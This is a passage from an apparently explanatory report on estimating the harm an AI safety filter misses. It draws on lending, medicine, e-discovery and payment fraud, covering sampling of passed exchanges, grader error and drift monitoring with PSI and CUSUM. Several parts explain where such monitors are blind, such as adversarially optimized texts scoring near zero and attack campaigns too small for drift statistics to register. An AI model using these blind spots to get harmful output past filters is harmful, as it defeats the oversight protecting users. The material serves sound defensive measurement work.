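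## How can the harm that a filter misses be estimated?

Missing labels for exchanges that a filter passed are harder to fill in than a lender's missing repayment records, because passed exchanges far outnumber blocked ones and nearly all are harmless. Grading a random sample of passed exchanges works in principle. But if 1 in 10,000 is harmful, the sample must include hundreds of thousands of exchanges, and even a very accurate grader will flag more harmless exchanges than harmful ones.

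Suppose the filter on the imaginary service blocks 50,000 of the 100 million exchanges, and 7,000 of these are harmful. The other 3,000 harmful exchanges pass. Recall is therefore 70%, and every million passed exchanges contain about 30 harmful ones. The developer sees the 50,000 blocks but has to work out how many of the blocked and passed exchanges are harmful.

### The missing labels change sides

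| | Cases that pass | Cases that the system stops |
|---|---|---|
| Loans | The borrower repays or defaults, typically within a year | Unknown |
| Card payments | The cardholder disputes a fraudulent payment, often weeks later | Unknown |
| Exchanges with an AI model | Rarely reviewed | A reviewer can read the request at once |

Payment fraud resembles lending in this respect. *SR-Fraud* (Tan, Ma and Zhang, 2026), a study of a payment system at the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, notes that missed fraud shows up in settled payments, but blocking a legitimate payment prevents the outcome that would have shown the block was a mistake.

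With a safety filter, the developer can read the blocked request. If the filter stopped the exchange before the model answered, the developer can also generate the answer and grade it without releasing it. A model can respond differently each time, so one answer may not be enough to judge the request. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) therefore estimates the probability that a given prompt produces a harmful answer. It uses importance sampling, which draws answers from a different model and weights each by how likely the original model was to write it. Ideally, the different model produces harmful answers more often.

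Exchanges that the filter passes get much less attention. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* lists classifiers, reasoning models, hash-matching, blocklists and user reports among the company's ways of finding violations. A user who wanted a harmful answer is unlikely to report getting one, and a disguised request that got past the filter may get past the other classifiers too. Even a reviewer who reads the exchange can't see what the user did with the answer.

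### Verification bias in medical tests

Doctors have the same problem with screening. They usually order a biopsy only after an abnormal scan, so they rarely find out which patients with normal scans were ill. The resulting error, called verification bias, makes a test's sensitivity (the medical term for recall) look too high.

Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, give an example with 500 patients. Of the 100 with abnormal scans, 75 have a biopsy, and 50 of those have cancer. Of the 400 with normal scans, only 40 have a biopsy, and 5 of those have cancer. Counting only the patients with biopsies gives a sensitivity of 50 out of 55, or 91%.

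The standard correction, by Begg and Greenes, assumes that patients without a biopsy have cancer as often as patients with the same scan result who had one. Two-thirds of the 100 abnormal scans gives 67 cancers, and one-eighth of the 400 normal scans gives 50. The corrected sensitivity is 67 out of 117, or 57%. In symbols, if reviewers check $v_1$ of $n_1$ flagged cases and find $d_1$ bad ones, and check $v_2$ of $n_2$ passed cases and find $d_2$:

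$$\text{recall} = \frac{n_1\,d_1/v_1}{n_1\,d_1/v_1 + n_2\,d_2/v_2}$$

The correction requires outcomes to be missing at random, which means that only the scan result may affect who gets a biopsy. A developer can guarantee this by choosing at random which passed exchanges to check. The requirement wouldn't hold for passed exchanges that users had reported.

The corrected sensitivity is unstable when $d_2$, the number of bad cases found among the passes, is small. If only one of the 40 patients had cancer instead of two, it would rise from 77% to 87%. Cronin and Vickers also describe a study of a cervical cancer test that found no missed cases and reported a corrected sensitivity of 100%. One missed case would have cut that to 70%. By contrast, a heart disease study with 32 missed cases reported 65%, and changing the 32 to 25 or 40 would have moved that by only about three points.

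A filter's $d_2$ will be very small unless the sample is very large. Suppose the filter's true recall is 70%, and the developer has correctly measured the 7,000 blocked harmful exchanges and grades 10,000 randomly chosen exchanges that the filter passed. The formula gives a recall of 100% if the developer finds no harmful exchange in the sample, 41% if they find one and 26% if they find two, so no possible result is close to the true figure.

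The same grader should judge both the blocked and the passed exchanges, preferably without knowing which are which. Having people judge the blocked exchanges and a model judge the passed ones is an example of what radiologists call differential verification. According to *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology*, using a better reference test for positive results than for negative ones overstates both sensitivity and specificity.

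### The rule of three

A random sample of 10,000 passes contains 0.3 harmful exchanges on average, so there is a 74% chance that it contains none. If the true rate is $p$, the chance of finding none in $n$ draws is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the largest rate that the result still leaves plausible:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If reviewers read 10,000 conversations that the filter passed and find nothing harmful, the rule of three puts the upper limit on the rate of missed harm at 3 in 10,000. Over 99.95 million passes, that comes to about 30,000 missed harmful exchanges. Recall could then be as low as 7,000 out of 37,000, or 19%, so finding no harm in the sample is compatible with a filter that misses four-fifths of the harm.

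### Sampling the discarded pile

Lawyers face a similar problem in document review. When a company has to hand over the documents relevant to a lawsuit, it often uses software to find them, and the other side wants to know how many the software missed. A common check is an elusion test, in which reviewers read a random sample of the documents the software discarded.

In a dispute between O2COOL and Deal Genius, according to a court decision on FindLaw, Deal Genius sampled 2,397 of 590,706 discarded documents and found two relevant ones. At that rate, the full discarded set would contain about 490 relevant documents, with a 95% range of about 60 to 1,800.

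Dimm (2017), in *Confirming Recall Adequacy With Unbiased Multi-Stage Acceptance Testing*, calculates that reviewers need about 400 relevant documents, drawn at random from the whole collection, to measure recall to within 5 percentage points. If 1 document in 10,000 is relevant, they have to read about four million documents to find that many.

Some lawyers suggest a quicker test that accepts the result if a sample of the discarded documents contains nothing relevant. Ruling out a recall below 70% in the imaginary service would require a sample of about 123,000 passed exchanges. But a filter with a recall of 90% would fail 71% of the time, because the sample would contain 1.2 harmful exchanges on average. Dimm shows that a system is more likely to fail the test than pass it unless its recall exceeds 94%. The test also gives a reviewer a lot of power, because calling one borderline document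 irrelevant can turn a failure into a pass.

Dimm's alternative samples from the whole collection in stages. For a target recall of 75%, reviewers first collect 25 relevant documents. They accept the system if it found at least 24 of them, reject it if it found 14 or fewer, and otherwise enlarge the sample, up to 400 relevant documents. Testing a filter with a recall of 95% this way would take an average of about 340,000 exchanges. A filter with a recall of 70% would take about 1.7 million, because it is harder to judge a recall so close to the target.

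ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution*, from an association of e-discovery specialists, warns that sampling only the discarded pile can overestimate recall. It recommends also sampling the documents that reviewers had already coded. For example, a filter developer that assumed every block was correct would calculate a recall of 50,000 out of 53,000, or 94%. The developer could easily check that assumption by reviewing a random sample of 1,000 blocks, which would put the number of harmful ones among all 50,000 at 7,000, give or take about 1,100.

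### When the grader makes mistakes

A language model can grade four million conversations, which is more than any team of people will read. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Pinterest that labels over a million items a day. The accuracy of labels has therefore become a bigger obstacle than their cost.

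If a grader wrongly marks just 1 in 1,000 harmless exchanges as harmful, then in a sample of 10,000 passed exchanges it will flag, on average, about 10 harmless ones along with the 0.3 that are harmful. Scaling up these results gives an estimate of 103,000 missed exchanges instead of 3,000, and a recall of 6%.

The Rogan-Gladen formula corrects a measured rate for known errors. If the grader catches a share $r$ of harmful exchanges and wrongly flags a share $f$ of harmless ones:

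$$\text{true rate} = \frac{\text{measured rate} - f}{r - f}$$

Dobi and colleagues use it when false positives become a noticeable part of the measured rate. It works less well on exchanges that a filter has passed, because $f$ has to be known very precisely. If the developer tests the grader on 100,000 harmless exchanges and it gets 100 wrong, the margin of error on $f$ is about 200 per million, which is much larger than the rate of 30 per million that the developer wants to measure.

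A better remedy is to have people reread everything the grader flags. In a sample of four million items that the filter passed, they would reread about 4,000 false flags and up to 120 correct ones, which a small team could do in a few weeks. Pinterest does something similar when its measured rate jumps. It labels the same items again and sends those with the most influence on the estimate to policy experts, because grader errors mostly push the estimate up when the content is rare.

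After people remove the grader's false positives, the count of missed harm will still be too low, because they never see the harmful exchanges that the grader missed. Those exchanges had already got past one classifier, so the grader may miss many of them too. If it detects only half, the developer will count 1,500 misses instead of 3,000 and report a recall of 82%. Pinterest keeps its grader separate from the models that enforce its rules, and tests it against human labels on random subsamples of the same daily sample. An AI developer can also use a much larger model for grading than for filtering, since it grades only a sample, and can show that model the whole conversation.

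### What sampling by score gains

Misses are probably more common among passed exchanges that scored just below the threshold. Suppose 2,000 of the 3,000 misses are in the top 5% of passed exchanges by score. That band holds about five million exchanges, so 400 per million are harmful. A random sample of 10,000 from the band would contain four harmful exchanges on average, compared with 0.3 in a sample of the same size from all passed exchanges. The chance of finding none would fall from 74% to 2%.

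Pinterest's system does this with continuous weights instead of bands. Leaving out a factor for how many people saw each item, the weight of an item with risk score $s$ is

$$w = s^{\gamma} + \varepsilon$$

and its chance of selection in each draw, $q$, is its weight divided by the total. After $m$ draws, each violating item counts as $1/(mq)$ items, which cancels out the preference for high scores. The small constant $\varepsilon$ gives even an item with a score of zero some chance of selection. Across three policy areas, sampling by score raised the share of violating items in the sample by a factor of 6 to 11.

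A larger exponent $\gamma$ makes the sample favour high-scoring items more strongly, but too large a value makes the estimate less precise. In a simulation by Dobi and colleagues, raising $\gamma$ from 0 to 1 narrowed the confidence interval by 46%. Raising it to 4 made the interval 2.9 times as wide as at 1, because a few low-scoring items carried very large weights.

For a filter, this is a serious limitation. Suppose the developer samples 9,000 exchanges from the top 5% of passes and 1,000 from the rest. The rest contains 1,000 misses among 95 million exchanges, so the sample has about a 1% chance of including one. If it does, that one miss counts as 95,000 in the estimate. The developer would therefore estimate about 2,000 misses in 99 studies out of 100, and about 97,000 in the remaining one. The method is unbiased because the estimates average out to the true number over many studies,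 but almost every individual estimate is too low.

Missed harm with low scores is a realistic worry, because the attacks that got past Biswas's detectors had average scores of 0.007 or less. So it seems better to report an estimate for the high-scoring band and a separate upper limit for everything below it. If a sample of 10,000 exchanges from the lower band contained no harmful ones, that limit would be about 28,500 harmful exchanges.

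Insurers face a similar choice about which claims to investigate. *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection* (2025) finds that investigating only the most suspicious claims can teach a model the wrong characteristics of fraud. It proposes selecting claims at random, with probability proportional to their predicted chance of fraud. A developer could also choose part of its sample by something other than the filter's score, such as whether the filter has blocked earlier requests from the same account. That might include disguised requests that score low, but it would miss people who use a new account for each attempt.

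### Bounds for loans that almost never default

Banks have a tool for estimating rates when they have seen few or no bad outcomes. Some portfolios, such as loans to governments or to other banks, can go years without a default, yet regulators won't accept a default probability of zero. Pluto and Tasche (2005), in *Estimating Probabilities of Default for Low Default Portfolios*, propose using an upper confidence bound as the estimate. With no defaults among $n$ borrowers and a confidence level of $\gamma$ (here a probability, not Pinterest's exponent), the bound is

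$$p \le 1 - (1-\gamma)^{1/n}$$

At 95% confidence, this bound is the rule of three. In their example of 800 borrowers with no defaults, the bound is 0.37%. If there have been a few defaults, the bound is the highest default rate at which the probability of seeing that many or fewer is still at least $1-\gamma$. With three defaults among the 800 borrowers, it rises to 0.97%.

The method transfers directly to a sample of passed exchanges, but the answer depends heavily on the confidence level. If no harm is found in a sample of 10,000 passed exchanges, the upper limit on missed harm is about 7,000 exchanges at 50% confidence, 30,000 at 95% and 69,000 at 99.9%. These limits correspond to a minimum recall of 50%, 19% and 9%. *Bayesian estimation of probabilities of default for low default portfolios* (2011) says that practitioners seem to use the Pluto-Tasche method widely, although critics find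 it too conservative. It offers a Bayesian version that doesn't need a confidence level. When defaults are only weakly correlated, the Bayesian estimates are similar to bounds at 50% to 75% confidence. For a developer who wants to know how much harm the filter could be missing, 95% confidence is probably more useful.

Pluto and Tasche also use data from riskier groups to bound the default rate of a small group, a method they call most prudent estimation. They divide the 800 borrowers into 100 in grade A, 400 in B and 300 in C, from safest to riskiest. Grade A alone has too few borrowers to give a tight bound. But if A is no riskier than B or C, the worst case for A is that all three grades have the same default rate, so its bound can use all 800 borrowers. The bound for B uses the 700 borrowers in B and C, and the bound for C uses the 300 in C. At 95% confidence, the upper bounds for A, B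 and C are 0.37%, 0.43% and 0.99%.

This part shouldn't carry over to filters. It would let a developer that had checked only 1,000 low-scoring passes also count 15,000 higher-scoring ones as evidence and report a limit 16 times lower. That is valid only if low-scoring exchanges are safer, but a successfully disguised harmful exchange also gets a low score. The ranking can fail even for loans. *Probabilistic Overview of Probabilities of Default for Low Default Portfolios* (2023) includes an example with 1,500 borrowers in which the bounds for the two riskiest grades come out in the wrong order.

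The simple formula also assumes defaults are independent. But a recession hits many borrowers at once, so a year without defaults may just have been a good year. Pluto and Tasche model this with a shared economic factor and a correlation of 12%, the lowest value the Basel banking rules then used for companies. This raises the 95% bound for grade C from 0.99% to 2.78%, and the 99.9% bound from 2.28% to 9.84%.

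Missed harm clusters too, because one jailbreak posted online can produce hundreds of similar misses in a week. If the developer samples exchanges at random from all of September's traffic, the bound still holds for September, however clustered the misses were. But it is weak evidence about October, when somebody may share a new method. The independence assumption also fails if the developer samples whole accounts, or one day's traffic, and counts every exchange as separate evidence. A correction like Pluto and Tasche's would need a correlation for jailbreaks, and no developer seems to have published one.

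### How platforms and AI developers measure prevalence

Social media companies have for years published estimates of missed harm, called prevalence, which is the share of views that went to content breaking a given rule. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) put adult nudity and sexual activity at 0.07% to 0.08% of Facebook views in the second quarter of 2026, and violent and graphic content at 0.20% to 0.21%. These rates are roughly 25 and 70 times the 30 per million in the imaginary service, so a sample of the same size would contain far more violations. Meta also reports that about 91% of its enforcement actions on Facebook were correct.

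Changes in how reviewers label content can shift these estimates as much as changes in the content itself. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) attributes an apparent rise in the measured prevalence of nudity on Instagram, from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11% at the end of 2025, to changes in reviewer training and workflow. Meta has since begun using AI to help measure prevalence, which could cause another such jump.

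Pinterest keeps its absolute rates confidential but publishes how sensitive its measurements are. With 10,000 to 100,000 labels a day, depending on the policy area, it can detect a change of 5% to 6.5% in prevalence from one week to the next.

OpenAI has come closest to estimating this harm for AI models. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, estimated how often five OpenAI models misbehaved in production, using at least about 200,000 conversations per model. A language model graded the answers in 19 categories, which included misuse, such as help with biological weapons or violent wrongdoing, and other faults, such as lying about tools. The rates are for the whole deployed system, including its safeguards, so the misuse rates in effect estimate missed harm. OpenAI published comparisons of the rates with its predictions but did not publish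 recall for any filter.

In the imaginary service, a random sample of 200,000 exchanges that the filter passed would contain about six harmful ones. If a perfect grader found six, the estimate of the filter's recall would range from 52% to 86%. That range is wide, but it would be enough to tell a decent filter from a bad one.

Outsiders can't sample production traffic, so Sheahan and Carroll also tested WildChat conversations as a substitute. They took about 100,000 of them, had each model write a new final answer, and compared the rates of misbehaviour with those in production. The predictions were off by a factor of 3.6 on average, and were far worse in six categories connected with agents, where a model uses tools and works through many steps. WildChat dates from 2023 and 2024, so it also can't show how often people now use newer jailbreaks.

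*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) applies the same method to OpenAI's recent traffic to predict a model's failure rates before launch. Its predictions were more accurate than those based on production conversations that the researchers had selected for being adversarial. That makes sense, because hard cases can show how a system fails but not how often.

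Measuring prevalence means examining the private conversations of people who have done nothing wrong. OpenAI removed identifying details and published only aggregate results. Pinterest doesn't use the labels to take action against anyone. That seems a sensible rule for AI developers too, with an exception for imminent danger.

### What payment-fraud teams do about blocked transactions

Fraud teams need another source of labels for the payments they block. *Machine Learning for Fraud Detection in E-Commerce* (Tax, de Vries and colleagues, 2021), a paper from Booking.com, suggests using control groups and other unbiased data to set thresholds.

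The payment company Stripe has used such a group. Manapat's *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models* describes letting through a random 5% of the payments that the model would have blocked. In the invented example, the model scores a million payments and marks 100,000 for blocking. Stripe releases 5,000 of these, and 4,000 turn out to be fraudulent. Each released payment represents 20 marked for blocking, so the model caught about 80,000 frauds. Chargebacks show that it missed another 10,000, so its recall is about 89% (80,000 of 90,000).

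Manapat then improves the design by releasing more payments near the threshold, where the model's predictions are uncertain, and hardly any with very high scores. The company can set aside a fixed amount, say $10,000 a month, for the fraud this lets through.

Other teams infer the missing labels. Tan and colleagues sort payments into five risk levels and block the top two. They decide which level-4 payments they can safely release by looking at how similar level-3 payments turned out. At eBay, the training data contained 3.91 million blocked payments and only 2.06 million approved ones with known outcomes. In *Dual-Stream LLM-Guided Reward Design for Reject-Inference-Aware Reinforcement Learning*, a language model wrote the reward and could use 14 signals to judge the blocked payments. It relied on the newest fraud score and the type of buyer, and did not use the scores that had caused the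 original blocks.

A safety team could use the Coinbase method in reverse. Reviewers can measure exactly what share of the exchanges that the filter only just blocked contained harmful requests. That share gives a rough estimate of the share among exchanges that the filter only just passed. Like any method that starts from the threshold, this one gives no information about misses with very low scores.

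### When is it acceptable to let blocked exchanges through?

Stripe's method makes sense for card fraud because the loss is a sum of money that the company can cap in advance. If the imaginary service let through a random 5% of the exchanges it blocks, it would answer 2,500 more, of which 350 would be harmful. Missed harm would rise by 12%, and the people who might be harmed wouldn't have agreed to the experiment.

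The developer would also learn very little from releasing blocked requests. Stripe has to release a payment to find out whether it was fraudulent, but a reviewer can judge most blocked requests by reading them and the answer the model would have given. Releasing them also wouldn't help find the 3,000 harmful exchanges that the filter passed.

Releasing a blocked exchange reveals what the user does next, which can matter when a request is ambiguous. For insults or spam, a developer might reasonably release a few exchanges close to the threshold, as Stripe does with payments. For weapons or child abuse, the developer should grade the blocked exchanges privately and put the rest of its effort into sampling exchanges the filter allowed.

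## What can the population stability index detect in a filter's traffic?

The population stability index (PSI) compares the current distribution of scores with the distribution at development. A bank can calculate it every month because it requires no repayment records, and a safety team can calculate it without labeling any exchanges. On a filter's traffic, PSI is good at detecting technical faults and large changes in how people use the service. It is close to useless for detecting an attack, because even an attack that doubles the amount of harm changes only a tiny share of the scores.

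### How the index works

The analyst divides the scores into bins and notes what share of cases fell into each bin at development, $e_i$, and what share falls into it now, $a_i$. Then

$$\mathrm{PSI} = \sum_i (a_i - e_i)\,\ln\frac{a_i}{e_i}$$

The two factors always have the same sign, so no bin can lower the total, and PSI is zero only if every share is unchanged.

PSI is a symmetric version of the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another by averaging the logarithm of the ratio between their shares. That divergence changes if the two distributions swap places. As Sudjianto and Burakov (2025), in *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Credit Risk Modeling*, show, PSI adds up both directions:

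$$\mathrm{PSI} = \sum_i a_i \ln\frac{a_i}{e_i} + \sum_i e_i \ln\frac{e_i}{a_i}$$

*The Population Resemblance Statistic* (Potgieter, Van Zyl and colleagues, 2023) traces the index's name and usual cut-offs to a 1994 book by Lewis. In Lewis's example, a PSI below 0.10 requires no action, a value between 0.10 and 0.25 calls for an investigation, and a value above 0.25 may mean rebuilding the scorecard. Lewis didn't derive these numbers from a statistical test or from any particular size of change.

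Ketchbrook Analytics' *Ongoing Monitoring*, a guide to a scorecard software package, works through an example with 1,000 farm loans at development and 200 new ones. The last column below gives the formula's results for the example's figures.

| Score | Share at development | Share last month | Contribution to PSI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 188–215 | 19.2% | 14.5% | 0.013 |
| 216–221 | 14.2% | 12.0% | 0.004 |
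| 222–227 | 19.4% | 15.0% | 0.011 |
| 228–237 | 15.3% | 17.5% | 0.003 |
| 238–241 | 16.6% | 14.5% | 0.003 |
| 242–274 | 15.3% | 26.5% | 0.062 |
| Total | 100% | 100% | 0.096 |

The guide rounds the total to 0.1 and recommends investigating, so the decision depends on the rounding. Almost two-thirds of the total comes from the top bin, which means the new applicants look safer than the old ones.

To find out why, an analyst can apply the same formula to the bins of a single characteristic, which gives the characteristic stability index. Ketchbrook Analytics uses a variant that multiplies each change in share by the points the scorecard awards. Poultry farms, which earn 97 points, more than almost any other type of farm, had risen from 10.3% to 22.5% of loans. Overall, changes in the mix of farm types raised the average score by about 3 points. The lender can then check whether a marketing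 campaign or the season explains the increase in poultry farms.

Checking each characteristic separately also reveals changes that cancel out in the score. Du Pisanie and colleagues simulated a population in which more people had no recent credit enquiries, which lowers risk, and more people had a credit card with another bank, which raises it. PSI was 0.20 for the credit card characteristic but only 0.02 when customers were grouped by predicted risk.

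### Objections to the cut-offs

Yurdakul (2018), in *Statistical Properties of Population Stability Index*, objects that banks use the cut-offs without knowing how often they cause false alarms or miss changes. Both rates depend on the sample size. If the population hasn't changed, PSI times the number of cases $n$ approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with one fewer degree of freedom than there are bins. With ten bins, chance alone therefore produces an average PSI of about $9/n$, which is 0.18 for 50 borrowers and 0.00009 for 100,000.

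In simulations by Potgieter and colleagues, 24% of samples of 50 borrowers had a PSI of at least 0.25 although the population had not changed. When the population had changed enough for a true PSI of 0.1, 55% of samples of 50 reached 0.25, but only 0.03% of samples of 500 did. The larger samples gave more accurate estimates, and the true value was below 0.25, so few of them should have reached it. But a rule is hard to defend when its results for the same change depend so much on sample size.

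Classical significance tests account for sample size, but in large samples they flag almost any change as significant. Du Pisanie and colleagues compare a group of 100,000 customers, 50% of them men, with another group of 100,000, 50.5% of them men. A Kolmogorov-Smirnov test gives a p-value of 0.15%, so a bank relying on it would have to call the population unstable.

A different problem is that PSI is very sensitive to growth in nearly empty bins. A bin that grows from 0.1% to 2% of cases adds 0.057 to PSI, about 33 times as much as a bin that grows by the same 1.9 points from 20%. If a bin was empty at development and one case now falls into it, PSI is infinite. This happened in simulations by du Pisanie and colleagues, for a balance characteristic whose distribution they hadn't changed.

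Statisticians have proposed several replacements:

- The **effect size** of a bin is $|a_i - e_i|/\sqrt{e_i(1-e_i)}$, and the analyst averages it over the bins with weights $e_i$. Du Pisanie and colleagues suggest treating an average above 0.1 as a change that matters in practice. For the farm loans it is 0.12, and for the change from 50% to 50.5% it is 0.01.
- The **overlapping statistic** adds up the smaller of the two shares in each bin. For the farm loans it is 87%, so 13% of the distribution has moved to other bins. It is the easiest of these measures to explain to a manager.
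- **Significance tests for PSI** replace the fixed cut-offs. Sudjianto and Burakov divide PSI by an estimated standard error and treat the result as normally distributed. That can't be right for an unchanged population, because PSI is never negative, so the chi-squared distribution seems safer.
- The **population resemblance statistic** comes from Potgieter and colleagues. Instead of testing for any change at all, it tests whether the population has moved further than the bank is willing to tolerate, such as 5 percentage points in any bin.

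None of these measures shows whether a change does damage. Folpmers (2021), in *Probability of Default Pros and Cons of the Population Stability Index*, points out that PSI doesn't account for how risky each bin is. In another simulation by du Pisanie and colleagues, small shifts in six characteristics raised the average default rate from 9.92% to 10.67%, but PSI for the risk groups was only 0.0055.

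### An attack campaign in ten bins

Suppose the imaginary service sorts its exchanges into ten score bins, each with 10% of normal traffic. An attack campaign then adds harmful exchanges until they make up a share $f$ of all traffic. They all fall into one low-score bin, since a score below the threshold is what an attacker wants. That bin's share rises to $0.1 + 0.9f$, every other bin's share falls to $0.1(1-f)$, and

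$$\mathrm{PSI} = 0.9f\,\bigl[\ln(1+9f) - \ln(1-f)\bigr] \approx 9f^2 \text{ for small } f$$

Because PSI depends on the square of $f$, a campaign a hundred times smaller has a PSI ten thousand times smaller.

| Change on the imaginary service | PSI |
|---|---|
| Campaign makes up 1 in 10,000 exchanges | 0.00000009 |
| Campaign makes up 1 in 100 exchanges | 0.0009 |
| Campaign makes up 1 in 8 exchanges | 0.10 |
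| Homework questions make up an extra quarter of traffic, spread over the three lowest bins | 0.13 |
| A new language makes up a fifth of traffic, spread over the two highest bins | 0.13 |
| A fault gives a fifth of exchanges the same default score | 0.23 |

A harmful campaign that makes up 1 in 10,000 exchanges doubles the amount of harm on the service, but it would have to be 1,250 times larger to raise the population stability index (PSI) to 0.10. The start of a school term could raise PSI above 0.10 without anyone sending a harmful request.

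A significance test doesn't solve this. In a sample of 100 million exchanges, chance alone produces an average PSI of 0.00000009, the same value the campaign produces. A chi-squared test at the 5% level would flag the campaign about half the time, but it would be just as likely to flag 10,000 extra requests for pancake recipes that landed in the same bin.

Finer bins don't help much either. If the campaign landed in a bin that normally held one exchange in a million, that bin would become about 100 times as full, but PSI would still be only 0.0005. Ten equal bins also hide changes at the threshold. If a filter blocks 0.05% of traffic, all the blocked exchanges fall within 1/200 of the top bin, so their number could double without changing PSI at all.

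### What PSI does catch

PSI works well when something changes the scores of a large share of traffic, as broken software often does. Pruitt (2010), of the credit card company PREMIER Bankcard, writes that the company uses PSI partly to detect data faults caused by program changes.

A similar fault can affect filters that reason before they answer. Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, tested reasoning models that had to return a safety score within a fixed number of tokens (word fragments). With a limit of 16, o3, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro used up their tokens before giving a score, and none returned a valid score on any of 100 attempts. If the surrounding software replaces an empty reply with a default score, the filter appears to be working, but the default score would fill one bin and PSI would jump.

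A change in the mix of languages is also easy to detect with PSI, and it matters if the filter scores harmless text too high in a language that has become more common. PSI doesn't measure whether the high scores are mistakes, so someone has to read a sample of the high-scoring text.

If a filter reads the underlying model's internal representations, as the Gemini probe does, an update to that model can change every score at once. *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust* (Sahoo, Jain and colleagues, 2026) simulated such updates by adding noise to the representations (embeddings) that a toxicity classifier reads. The classifier's AUC fell from at least 0.85 to about 0.50, no better than guessing, while its average confidence fell only from 0.85 to 0.73. A team watching average confidence might have mistaken this failure for a slight drop in the classifier's confidence.

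The simulation probably exaggerates the danger. Sahoo and colleagues describe noise of 0.02 as turning an embedding by about one degree, but under their own formula for random noise, 0.02 in each of 896 dimensions would turn it by about 30 degrees. They also acknowledge that real updates may behave differently. The advice to retest such a filter on labeled examples whenever the model beneath it changes still seems right. PSI over score bins might have detected a change, but it couldn't have shown that the ranking had become random.

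### When the mix changes and the model doesn't

A performance measure can get worse even when the model has not. Wang (2026), in *A Counterfactual Diagnostic Framework for Explaining KS Deterioration*, simulates a lender with two products. The scorecard separates good and bad borrowers well on product A and poorly on product B. When the mix of A to B changes from 70:30 to 30:70, the KS statistic for the whole portfolio falls from 59.8% to 45.8%, although the scorecard still ranks borrowers within each product as well as before.

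Wang proposes checking possible causes in order:

1. Resample the data to see whether the fall in KS is larger than chance would explain.
2. Give each old case a weight equal to its product's share now divided by its share then, and recalculate the old KS. In the example, borrowers with product A get a weight of 0.43 and those with product B get 2.33. The remaining change in KS is only −1.5%, so the mix explains nearly all of the fall.
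3. If a large gap remains, reweight the old cases again so that their other characteristics match today's.
4. Treat whatever is left as a fault in the model.

In one simulation of the third step, the share of a high-risk group rose from 35% to 75%, and KS fell from 51.3% to 21.5%. Reweighting the old data gave 20.7%, so the change in applicants accounted for the fall. In another, the scores had become less accurate, and KS fell from 74.6% to 27.3%. Reweighting the old data gave 75.4%, so a change in applicants did not explain that fall. The causes were known in both simulations, and they will rarely be so easy to separate in real portfolios.

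The same thing happens to a filter's false positive rate. Suppose a service receives only short coding prompts and harmless cybersecurity questions, for which the Gemini probe's rates were 0.7% and 6.7%. If cybersecurity questions grew from 1% to 10% of traffic, the overall rate would rise from 0.76% to 1.3%. A developer who saw only the overall rate might look for a fault in the probe, even though the probe hadn't changed.

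Recall can also change when the mix of requests changes, but the bank's interpretation is misleading for a filter. Suppose a filter catches 90% of plain harmful requests and 30% of disguised ones. If the disguised share of harmful requests rises from 20% to 60%, recall falls from 78% to 54%. A bank would call this a mix effect and leave the model alone. But the developer needs to retrain the filter, because people have moved to the kind of request it handles badly.

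### Drift monitors for language-model traffic

*Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) treats monitoring as change-point detection, in which an alarm rule must balance false alarms against delay in detecting a real change. It notes that the change may be in the model, its tools or its refusal policy, as well as in what users ask.

Leong tested such alarms on the scores of four safety filters. The main alarm used the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance to compare the latest 100 or 200 scores with a stored reference. When a stream of harmless prompts switched completely to mostly harmful ones, the alarm went off correctly in 87% of 800 runs. With the 100-score window, it took an average of about 40 prompts to detect the switch.

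Small changes were much harder to detect. When only some of the prompts changed, this alarm detected the change only once they made up about 20% of the stream. Two methods that accumulate small deviations over time, CUSUM and EWMA, detected a 4% share in a simulation, but took over 900 prompts to do so. A campaign that makes up 1 in 10,000 exchanges is 400 times smaller than that 4%. The amount of data needed usually grows with the square of that factor, so CUSUM might need roughly 150 million exchanges to detect it.

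Even that assumes the attacks raise the scores. In another test, Leong used 22 texts optimized to evade one of the filters. Most of them scored about 0.01 on it, and its alarm worked in only 2 of 40 runs. The same texts raised the scores of a different filter, Llama Guard, whose alarm worked in 14 of 40. There were too few texts to give reliable detection rates, but the results suggest running a second filter on a sample of traffic and looking for disagreements.

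Variety in harmless prompts also caused false alarms. When Leong replaced uniform harmless prompts with a mixture that included code, creative writing and longer conversations, the false alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. Setting the alarm's threshold on the mixed traffic lowered the rate to 2.6%. For CUSUM, two runs of the same experiment gave false alarm rates of 100% and 6.6%, and nobody has explained the difference. Developers should therefore calibrate any such alarm on their own traffic.

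*Privacy-Preserving Data Drift Detection and Recovery for Large-Scale LLM Applications* (Levit, Ledgard and colleagues, 2026) describes a Microsoft system that works more like the bank's index for single characteristics. The system records each interaction on 21 dimensions. A language model labels some, such as intent and subject, while ordinary software reads others, such as language and length, from the interaction's metadata. Only these labels leave the protected environment, and the system adds them up daily. It compares their distributions using the Jensen-Shannon distance, which is related to PSI but can't exceed 1, so an empty category can't make it infinite.

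The system is meant to keep test sets similar to live traffic for a product with hundreds of millions of users, which would help a filter developer too. But a campaign that made up 0.01% of traffic would also be too small to notice in these daily totals.

### Counts, clusters and replays

To notice rare events, a developer has to count them separately instead of measuring their effect on all traffic. The simplest method is a control chart of the filter's daily blocks on one topic. Suppose the imaginary service handles a million exchanges a day and normally blocks 20 about biological weapons. If blocks occur independently, the standard deviation of the daily count is the square root of 20, or about 4.5. An alarm set three standard deviations above the average, at 34 blocks or more, would go off by chance about once a year.

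A campaign that makes up 1 in 10,000 exchanges sends 100 requests a day. If the filter catches only a fifth of them, the average rises to 40 blocks a day, and the chart has about an 85% chance of raising the alarm on the first day, whereas PSI would not detect the campaign in the same traffic.

CUSUM can find a smaller increase in the count. With $x_t$ for the number of blocks on day $t$, it keeps a running total of the excess over an allowance $k$ and never lets it fall below zero:

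$$S_t = \max(0,\; S_{t-1} + x_t - k)$$
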